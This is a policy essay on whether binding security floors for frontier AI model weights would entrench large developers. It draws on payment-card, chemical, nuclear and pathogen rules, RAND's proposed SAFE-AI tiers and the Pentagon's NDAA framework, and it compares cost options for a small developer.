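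Anthropic is clearer about its exemption. It adds that an agency should hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or test results. Within the covered group, this rule comes close to the principle behind a uniform floor. But a small firm outside that group would have no obligations, even if its model were equally capable.

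### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who accused the leading AI companies of trying to form a cartel after Amodei proposed in September 2026 that they slow down together and admit outside evaluators.

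Townhall's main economic argument is that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. It prefers liability, which grows with the harm a product does, and objects that Amodei's September essay doesn't discuss liability. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

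Both companies reply that their proposals aim at a few powerful developers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources, especially at small companies, from work that would do more for safety. He supports strong security standards and independent audits for the companies with the most capable systems. A single national rulebook would save both small companies and OpenAI some legal work, so Lehane's argument doesn't show whose interests the company has in mind.

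OpenAI and Anthropic have a better answer on liability than Townhall suggests. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. Under Anthropic's June framework, obeying a federal law shouldn't give a developer immunity, or even a presumption in its favour, under state law. Liability also does little to make a small developer careful about a catastrophe. If thieves used a 40-person firm's model to start an epidemic, the firm would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage.

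The size exemption is the biggest problem for the simple version of the charge. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with fixed costs would ask for a rule that covers them, but Anthropic has asked for one that exempts them. The rivals it would still cover are companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for security more easily than Anthropic can. Townhall itself reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a profitable year. If fixed costs favour richer companies, they should favour Meta over Anthropic.

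Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to regulation because its open models compete with closed ones. That may be true of a rule that restricts publishing weights. A security floor exempts published weights, so it would not apply to Meta's open models.

Still, an exemption doesn't prove good intentions, because a leading company loses little by sparing firms too small to threaten it, and sparing them makes the rule easier to pass. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) compares the audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth where a start-up must pay to join the frontier companies. In her view, OpenAI's promise to protect innovation means little until someone specifies where the line is and who bears the cost.

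Where the revenue threshold is set makes a large difference. Security that costs $50 million takes half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only a tenth if the company doesn't have to pay until it earns $500 million. The delay helps a start-up that is growing steadily, but it doesn't help the public if the start-up's weights are already dangerous when it earns $100 million.

The exemption may also help ventures backed by billions of dollars more than it helps small startups. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act but points out that a research venture with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and still fall outside the Act's top tier.

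### Who writes the standard and who already meets it

Even if every start-up is exempt, the leading companies can gain an advantage through the details of a standard. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers, academics and national security agencies to develop methods for measuring AI progress. Khan accepts that some industry help is unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. She worries that CAISI would lend government authority to the companies' preferences. She suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final decision on their content.

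The same problem can arise with a list of security controls. Suppose a leading company limits outgoing data with one kind of network equipment and persuades a regulator to require that kind. The company pays nothing extra, while a rival that achieves the same protection another way has to rebuild its network. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally recommend what has worked for them. A regulator can reduce the advantage by accepting any measure shown to stop the same attacker.

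Anthropic's proposal for channels through which developers can report distillation attacks clearly serves both the public and the company. In these attacks, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities, and it also gives competitors a cheap way to catch up. Weight security similarly protects both the public and a company's most valuable asset.

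The companies can also influence the rules through staffing. A government that wants to evaluate frontier models has to hire people who know how to build them, and most of those people work for the developers or used to. Khan calls a revolving door nearly unavoidable and recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's blueprint proposes fast hiring and temporary tours of duty in government but doesn't mention such protections.

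The choice of outside evaluators raises the same concern. According to The American Conservative, METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These ties are a good reason not to let one organisation decide whether Anthropic's security is adequate, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and a small field will have many such connections.

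The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recommendation that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer. Anthropic's framework includes some sensible remedies, such as a common industry fund to pay evaluators and random assignment of the best-rated ones. Khan points to a more direct option. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could assess them all itself, which might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

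The advantage of already complying is harder to remove. A floor at SL3 fits Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing. A public-spirited regulator would probably also choose that floor first, to raise security at the weakest developers. A company's motive for supporting the rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule is good. A more useful test is whether each requirement would stop a real attacker and whether a cheaper one would work as well.

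A floor at SL4 would be a better test of sincerity, since the leaders would have to spend heavily themselves.

### Fewer holders and fewer targets

If a security floor does keep some developers out of the market, their exclusion also has a benefit, because each additional holder of dangerous weights gives thieves another target. If each of *n* holders has the same independent chance *p* of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

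| Holders | Chance of a theft if *p* is 5% | Chance of a theft if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% |

By this reckoning, a government that lets the number of holders of model weights double has to cut each one's risk roughly in half to keep the total risk the same. This makes it harder to have both a competitive industry and secure weights.

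This doesn't mean governments should try to shrink the industry. Ten developers that each have a 1% risk of theft expose the public less than three that each have a 5% risk. If five developers each had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 22.6%. A floor that only discouraged one of them would lower that chance to 18.5%, while better security that cut the risk to 1% at all five would lower it to 4.9%. A developer well behind the frontier should hardly be counted.

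The assumptions also favour a small number of holders. In reality, a state that has two targets instead of ten can put more people and money into attacking each. A company that takes over its rivals' customers may also open more data centres, hire more staff and make more copies of its models, all of which give thieves more opportunities. Nobody appears to have measured whether a more concentrated AI industry loses fewer secrets.

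Concentrating frontier AI development in a few companies creates dangers unrelated to theft. If only two or three developers remain, customers have little choice about price or terms. A government that depends on those developers for its defence may hesitate to suspend the work of any of them, however careless that developer has been. Outside researchers also find it harder to test claims about what frontier models can do when fewer independent laboratories can build one.

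Limiting the number of holders would also let officials decide who may compete. The investor Marc Andreessen claims that Biden administration officials told him AI would be a game of "two or three big companies" working closely with the government, and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. His account comes from *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), a partisan PJ Media column that gives only his side, and he funds start-ups for a living. Whether or not he remembers the meetings correctly, few people would trust every future government to choose who may compete.

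Governments can reduce the number of targets without reducing the number of developers, because each site that stores a copy of a model's weights is a target. A company that stores its weights in ten data centres may be able to serve its customers from six. If a regulator made every holder justify each copy, the companies with the most copies, usually the large ones, would have the most work to do.

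## Rules that combine a common floor with higher tiers

A law can set one security floor for all holders of frontier-class weights without treating them identically. Regulators in other industries check small firms less often, fit security measures to the site, accept substitute measures or help with the cost. Some let a small firm leave dangerous material with an organisation better at guarding it.

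### Payment cards: one standard, lighter checks for small shops

Any business that handles card payments has to meet the same security standard, PCI DSS, however few sales it makes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Do small merchants with limited transaction volumes need comply with PCI DSS?* (2015) adds that small merchants often have less work to do, because they have fewer systems to protect. Each card company decides how much proof it wants from a merchant. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* sets four levels:

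| Level | Transactions a year | Yearly proof | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Full assessment report | An approved outside assessor, a certified employee or an executive |
| 2 | Over 1 million, up to 6 million | Questionnaire | The merchant, plus an assessor or certified employee for some versions |
| 3 | Over 20,000 and up to 1 million, counting online sales only | Questionnaire | The merchant |
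| 4 | All others | Questionnaire | The merchant |

The checks are less demanding than they appear. Even at Level 1, one of the merchant's own executives can sign the report unless a law or regulation forbids it. Mastercard lists a questionnaire for merchants at Levels 3 and 4 but doesn't require them to prove to Mastercard that they comply. Their banks only have to show that they have a risk-management programme.

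Under Visa's *PCI DSS compliance* rules, a merchant's bank is responsible for the merchant's security and pays any penalty, so it has a reason to care about that security. A law on model weights could similarly penalise cloud hosts that rent computers to developers with poor security. A host already knows a good deal about a developer's systems and can refuse to serve that developer, although a strict host would lose customers.

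Mastercard requires every third-party processor, meaning a company that processes payments for others, to undergo a full yearly assessment by an approved outside assessor, regardless of its transaction volume. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect every cloud host or evaluator that holds a copy of the weights, even one with ten employees.

The comparison doesn't hold for small developers. A shop with 5,000 card sales a year can lose the details of at most a few thousand cards, so the number of transactions is a decent measure of what a thief could take, but a developer with 40 employees can lose an entire frontier model. Mastercard's levels are therefore closer to tiers based on danger than to tiers based on company size, and they don't justify lighter checks on a small firm whose model is as dangerous as a large company's.

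Light checks have also missed major security flaws in shops. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a fake online shop with 35 kinds of security flaw, 29 of which a remote scan should find. They bought scans from six companies, at prices from about $250 to $2,995 a year. All six companies certified versions of the shop that still had major flaws. When the researchers scanned 1,203 real shops with their own tool, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The study didn't test on-site audits, which may work better.

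### What happens when firms vouch for themselves

Like the shops, American defence contractors and health care providers that vouched for their own security often fell short when audited. Mitch and colleagues report that the 2019 audit of contractors found poor handling of known software flaws, weak protection of sensitive information and missing multifactor authentication.

These results don't show how many firms would have failed stricter checks, and the auditors may have picked firms they already suspected. But all three rules were binding, and the missing measures were mostly basic ones such as multifactor authentication, which a firm needs even for SL1.

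A regulator with too few staff doesn't help much. The American health-privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the health department had just 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. A floor for frontier-class weights would cover perhaps a few dozen holders, so a small team could visit all of them every year. The main excuse for self-certification in other industries, that there are too many firms to inspect, wouldn't apply.

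Yearly visits can still miss a lot. Verizon (2022) reported that only 43.4% of organisations maintained full compliance with the payment-card standard in 2020, up from 27.9% the year before. Verizon sells security assessments, so it benefits from reporting low compliance, but firms could plausibly improve their security for an assessment and let it lapse afterwards. Inspectors of AI developers should probably make some visits unannounced and require continuous monitoring between visits.

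### Chemicals, nuclear material and pathogens

The American programme for chemical plants, known as CFATS, set its tiers by the danger of what was on the site. It covered anyone with more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals, from an individual to a large company. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process* describes how it worked (CISA is the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency):

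1. Within 60 days of acquiring the chemical, the owner reported it to CISA.
2. CISA decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers.
3. A high-risk site assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan suited to its tier and circumstances.
4. CISA reviewed the plan, sent an inspector to verify it and came back later to see whether the site was following it.

Sites in the two lower tiers could choose a faster route. Under it, CISA accepted each site's plan unless it was deficient on its face, and inspected the site only afterwards.

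Most owners had little to do beyond reporting. According to CISA's account in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, the agency screened more than 40,000 sites and judged 3,200 of them, about 8%, to be high-risk. It carried out about 160 inspections a month, enough to reach each high-risk site roughly every 20 months, and more than a third of the inspections found security gaps. CISA also claims that the programme improved security at these sites by nearly 60% on average. That figure is hard to interpret, and CISA was arguing for the programme's return at the time, but the inspections clearly found problems that the owners had missed or ignored.

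American rules for nuclear material also set requirements by what is on the site, regardless of the owner's size. Sites with at least two kilograms of plutonium or five kilograms of highly enriched uranium need the strictest protection, and smaller amounts require less. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must register with the government, submit their staff to background checks and write a security plan based on their site's risks. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, must meet extra requirements, including continuing assessment of the people who work with them.

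Pathogens are the best comparison for model weights. Half the plutonium needed for a bomb is much less useful than all of it, so it makes sense to set security tiers for plutonium by quantity. A laboratory can grow more of a virus from a tiny sample, and the rules for live pathogens apply to any amount. Weights are just as easy to multiply, so an evaluator with one copy needs the same protection as a developer with fifty.

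Weights are harder to regulate than either in one respect, because a developer often doesn't know what its model can do until after training. A chemical plant knows what it has ordered, and a 60-day delay in reporting it is tolerable. A CFATS-style rule for AI would therefore need the report before training starts, and the regulator would have to assign a provisional tier based on the planned compute and the developer's forecast.

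CFATS also relied heavily on the regulator. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 government audit which found that the department in charge hadn't updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Guidance that old would be useless for AI developers, whose attackers and systems change every few months.

The programme's legal authority then expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 that month to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the authority has not been restored. The administration's proposed budget for 2026 would have cut $40 million and 178 full-time posts from the programme, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

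When the programme lapsed, CISA immediately lost the power to inspect sites, require reports or make owners follow their plans. It estimated that at least 180 new sites acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months without having to report them. A security floor for model weights shouldn't depend on a vote every few years, because one senator's objection can cause even a popular programme to lapse. Writing the basic duty to protect weights into the statute would also be safer, because courts could still enforce it if the agency lost money or staff.

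### Accepting another way to reach the same result

The chemical programme, like the payment-card standard, allowed substitutes for required measures. Sites could submit an alternative security programme in place of the standard plan. If a site had trouble meeting a requirement, CISA's inspectors could work with it on other measures, as long as they didn't reduce security.

For some parts of weight security, a regulator can measure whether a substitute measure works. Suppose a rule says that copying out the full weights must take at least six months. A large company might meet it with equipment that limits the speed of every connection out of its data centres. A 40-person laboratory could meet it for much less money by keeping the weights on one cluster with no outside connection, and an inspector can test both arrangements.

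Protection against insiders is harder to compare. The laboratory might argue that it doesn't need a formal programme because all 40 employees know one another. This may help them notice a colleague behaving oddly, but it does little against someone who has accepted a bribe and behaves normally. An inspector has no simple way to judge how much vetting this familiarity replaces.

Substitutes work best for measures whose results can be tested. For vetting, staff training and similar duties, a fixed list is probably safer. It also helps if the regulator, or an assessor it chooses, decides what counts as equivalent, because a small developer that hires its own assessor can keep looking until it finds one who agrees.

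### RAND's model regimes

Mitch and colleagues combine several of these methods in three model regimes for AI security and compare them with a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves. They rate each one on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well it limits the burden on industry, so a "low" in the last column means a heavy burden.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Security | Compliance | Keeps burden down |
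|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody is bound | Low | Low | High |

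The researchers based the ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and they acknowledge that too little public data existed on firms' security to tell which kind of regime works best. Still, the pattern is believable, because the measures that would stop a state agency are also the expensive ones.

SAFE-AI is the closest of the four to a floor with tiers. Congress would create the regime and put a new institute in the Commerce Department in charge, built from the existing AI standards centre, CAISI. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the tiers by training compute. The researchers suggest these thresholds:

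| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Required security | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10²⁶ | The common baseline, plus defences that hold against states | Regular audits, attempted break-ins by government teams, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | The common baseline | Yearly audit |
| 3 | Under 10²³ | The common baseline | The developer registers its models and certifies itself |

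The baseline would be a fixed list of specific controls, which could roughly match SL3. For the highest tier, the institute would also set outcomes at about SL3 to SL4 and let the developer choose how to achieve them. Checks would increase with the risk.

Neither revenue nor headcount affects the tier. The established firm, the laboratory with no revenue and the small firm from the earlier comparison all trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so all three would be in Tier 1. If the small firm had needed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build the same dangerous model, it would fall to Tier 2, where it would still have to meet the baseline and undergo a yearly audit. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, it would have no obligations. A big advantage of having a floor below the top tier is that a model below a threshold still gets decent protection.

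But the suggested floor is much too low in compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a developer of a similar model today would have to meet something like SL3, although anyone can download far better models for free. The table sets no lower limit for Tier 3. The researchers say elsewhere that only developers above a risk threshold would be covered, so the board would presumably add one. The floor should start well above 10²³ and exempt models no more capable than the best published ones. That change alone would remove much of the burden behind SAFE-AI's "low" rating.

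The proposed fines could also fail to deter small developers. They would start at $10 million for the worst violations and could grow by $5 million a day, but the researchers suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. With that cap, the small firm with $100 million in revenue would pay at most $2 million, far less than it would spend on complying if SL3 cost $50 million a year. The laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing. The institute could also stop a company from training or deploying models until it fixed serious problems, and for small developers that power would matter much more than the fines.

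The electricity grid, where one careless company can cause a blackout for its neighbours, is a useful precedent for the industry-run alternative. American power companies followed voluntary reliability rules for decades after a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people. Some didn't fully comply, and the industry body itself asked Congress for the authority to punish them. It got that authority in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI developers could also start with a voluntary certificate, but it would be better to make it binding before a comparable failure occurs.

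Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, released a framework in October that resembles SAFE-AI. It calls for NIST standards, independent audits, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and closer oversight of models with dangerous capabilities, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It has no bill text yet and does not specify penalties.

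### The Pentagon's security framework

Congress has already ordered one design that combines a common floor with higher tiers, though only for the military's suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems that the department acquires. The text expressly includes model weights (reproduced in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

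The act requires protection proportional to the national security risk if someone stole or tampered with the system. For the most capable systems, protection must be "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", meaning the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. The act doesn't mention RAND's levels, but protection of that kind is presumably meant to stop foreign states.

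The section has no exemption for small companies. It applies to anyone with a defence contract to develop, deploy, store or host a covered system, including cloud hosts, which most other rules don't cover. The department must tailor the requirements to each of those tasks and weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A small supplier could therefore get lighter requirements because it does less with the system, but not simply because it is small.

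The department can impose a rule quickly by writing it into procurement contracts, but the rule then covers only companies that want those contracts. A developer with a dangerous model and no military customers would not have to follow it. RAND's scheme for federal use has the same limit.

The act gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to update Congress on its progress, but set no deadline for the framework itself. Neither the update nor a draft of the framework appears to be public. Two related projects are easy to confuse with this one. Section 1512 covers the department's own AI security policy, with a report due by 31 August 2026, and a separate framework for assessing AI models is due in June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

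The framework may also have lost the scheme it was meant to build on. Congress wanted it to build on existing programmes as far as feasible, and named CMMC, the certification scheme for defence contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) read the section to mean the department would add AI security to that scheme. Six months later the department suspended CMMC's second phase. The suspension doesn't block the AI requirements, because the act allows the department to impose them in other ways, but officials must now decide whether to add new, more demanding duties to a scheme they have just paused.

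### Time, money and free testing

A government can keep the same floor for everyone and help small developers reach it. Similar help already exists in other industries. CISA still offers chemical sites free security assessments on request, though it can no longer compel them to do anything. Teams from CISA and the National Security Agency test defence contractors' systems for free by trying to break in, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that these teams test AI developers' systems too.

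Free testing is probably the best value. A small developer can't easily hire people who attack networks as well as a state does, and the government already employs such people. The tests also give the regulator evidence about security that it couldn't get from paperwork. But the tests only find vulnerabilities, and the developer still has to pay to fix them.

Giving a company an extra year to reach SL3 costs the government little, but if the weights already exist, a crime syndicate has that year to steal them. The developer should have that time before it trains a frontier-class model, when there are no weights to steal. Since SL3 should take no more than a year, a company that starts when it begins planning the training run might lose little time. SAFE-AI would also give developers a deadline to repair faults that an inspection finds, such as 30 days for critical faults and 90 for moderate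 ones. That seems reasonable if the institute can suspend work in the meantime.

When the security floor is binding, a grant to help a developer meet it is in effect a subsidy for competition. Without the grant, a developer that can't afford the floor isn't allowed to train the model, so there is no model to steal and taxpayers pay nothing. The grant lets the developer go ahead, which adds a competitor but also another target for thieves. The government should therefore decide whether it wants another frontier developer before it pays for one. When the floor isn't binding, a grant does improve security, because the developer would otherwise train the model and protect it badly.

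### Keeping the weights in someone else's facility

A small developer could also train and run its model inside a secure facility owned by a cloud company, a group of developers or the government. Its researchers would work through controlled connections, and the full weights would never leave the building.

Many shops already do this with card data. They send it straight to a payment company and never store it, so a thief who breaks into the shop's systems finds little to steal. The payment company faces the strictest assessment because it holds card data from thousands of shops.

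American agencies have a similar arrangement for AI, with access to several leading models through cloud services that the government has approved. But Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets a developer sell to agencies without applying the full set of controls to its own development systems. A model may be well protected in the approved cloud while another copy sits on the developer's own servers. Shared custody works only if the facility holds every copy of the model, including the checkpoints that the developer saves during training.

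The obvious objection is that five models in one building make a very attractive target. As before, five small developers that each face a 5% risk of theft a year have a 22.6% chance of losing at least one model between them. On average, thieves take a quarter of a model a year. If they move into one facility and any break-in exposes all five models, the comparison depends on how much a second stolen model matters:

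- If the models can replace one another, the first theft does nearly all the harm. The shared facility is safer as long as its own risk is below 22.6%.
- If each model is dangerous in a different way, the harm grows with the number stolen. The facility then has to keep its risk below 5% to be an improvement.

A shared facility should manage 5%, because five developers together can pay for better guards, equipment and monitoring than any of them could alone. But a state might try much harder to break into one building holding five models than into any single start-up. The facility could keep each developer's weights on a separate network with separate staff, so that a breach of one network doesn't expose the rest.

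The other weakness is dependence on the host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computers and also develop their own models, so a small developer might have to leave its most valuable asset, its model weights, with a competitor. The host could raise its prices, give its own teams the best chips or learn a lot from watching how the small developer trains its models. Chips that decrypt weights only internally would stop the host from reading them, but the host could still end the contract.

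A government-owned facility avoids the commercial conflict but creates a political one. Officials could favour some tenants over others, and foreign customers might not trust a model hosted in an American government building. A law could reduce both problems by requiring approved hosts to offer all tenants the same terms and let them move to another approved site. The option to move requires at least two approved sites with spare capacity, which may be hard to arrange while AI chips are scarce.

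### One small developer under three designs

The small firm from the earlier comparison has $100 million in revenue, spends $200 million a year on AI and plans to train a model that could help a skilled team develop a new pathogen. Suppose the floor is SL3 and meeting it independently would cost the firm $50 million a year, including $2 million for a full outside assessment. A shared facility spends $75 million a year on security and splits the cost equally among five tenants. These figures are invented.

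| | Same floor, lighter checks | Same floor, time and public aid | Shared custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm must do | Build SL3 before training and certify itself each year | Build SL3 before training, with a year's notice, and pass a full assessment | Train and run the model in the facility, keep no other copy, vet its own staff |
| What the firm pays a year | $48 million | $25 million for two years, then $50 million | $15 million to the host and $3 million for vetting and secure offices |
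| Share of its AI budget | 24% | 12.5%, then 25% | 9% |
| What others pay a year | Nothing | Taxpayers pay $25 million for two years, plus the cost of government testing | The other four tenants pay $60 million |

Lighter checks are not worth using for a model this dangerous. They save the firm only 4% of its bill, because nearly all the money goes on the security itself, and the public loses most of its assurance that the security exists.

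Public aid halves the cost of security at first, but the firm needs enough revenue to pay the full cost in the third year. If its revenue doesn't grow, the government has to extend the grant or let the firm give up a model that taxpayers have already helped to protect. A loan repaid as the firm grows would cost the public less, but it would leave a struggling firm with debt on top of its security costs.

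Shared custody is the cheapest option for the firm, as long as the other tenants join. With only one other tenant, the firm's share of the facility's bill rises to $37.5 million and its total cost to $40.5 million, or about 20% of its AI budget. A government that wants small developers to use such a facility might therefore have to pay for the empty places in the early years.

The saving would be larger if the model's capabilities required SL4, which few small firms could meet alone. The firm would also depend more on its host. If the host ended the contract, the firm would have to move the weights to another approved site or delete them, so the contract should guarantee at least as much notice as the firm would need to build its own secure site.
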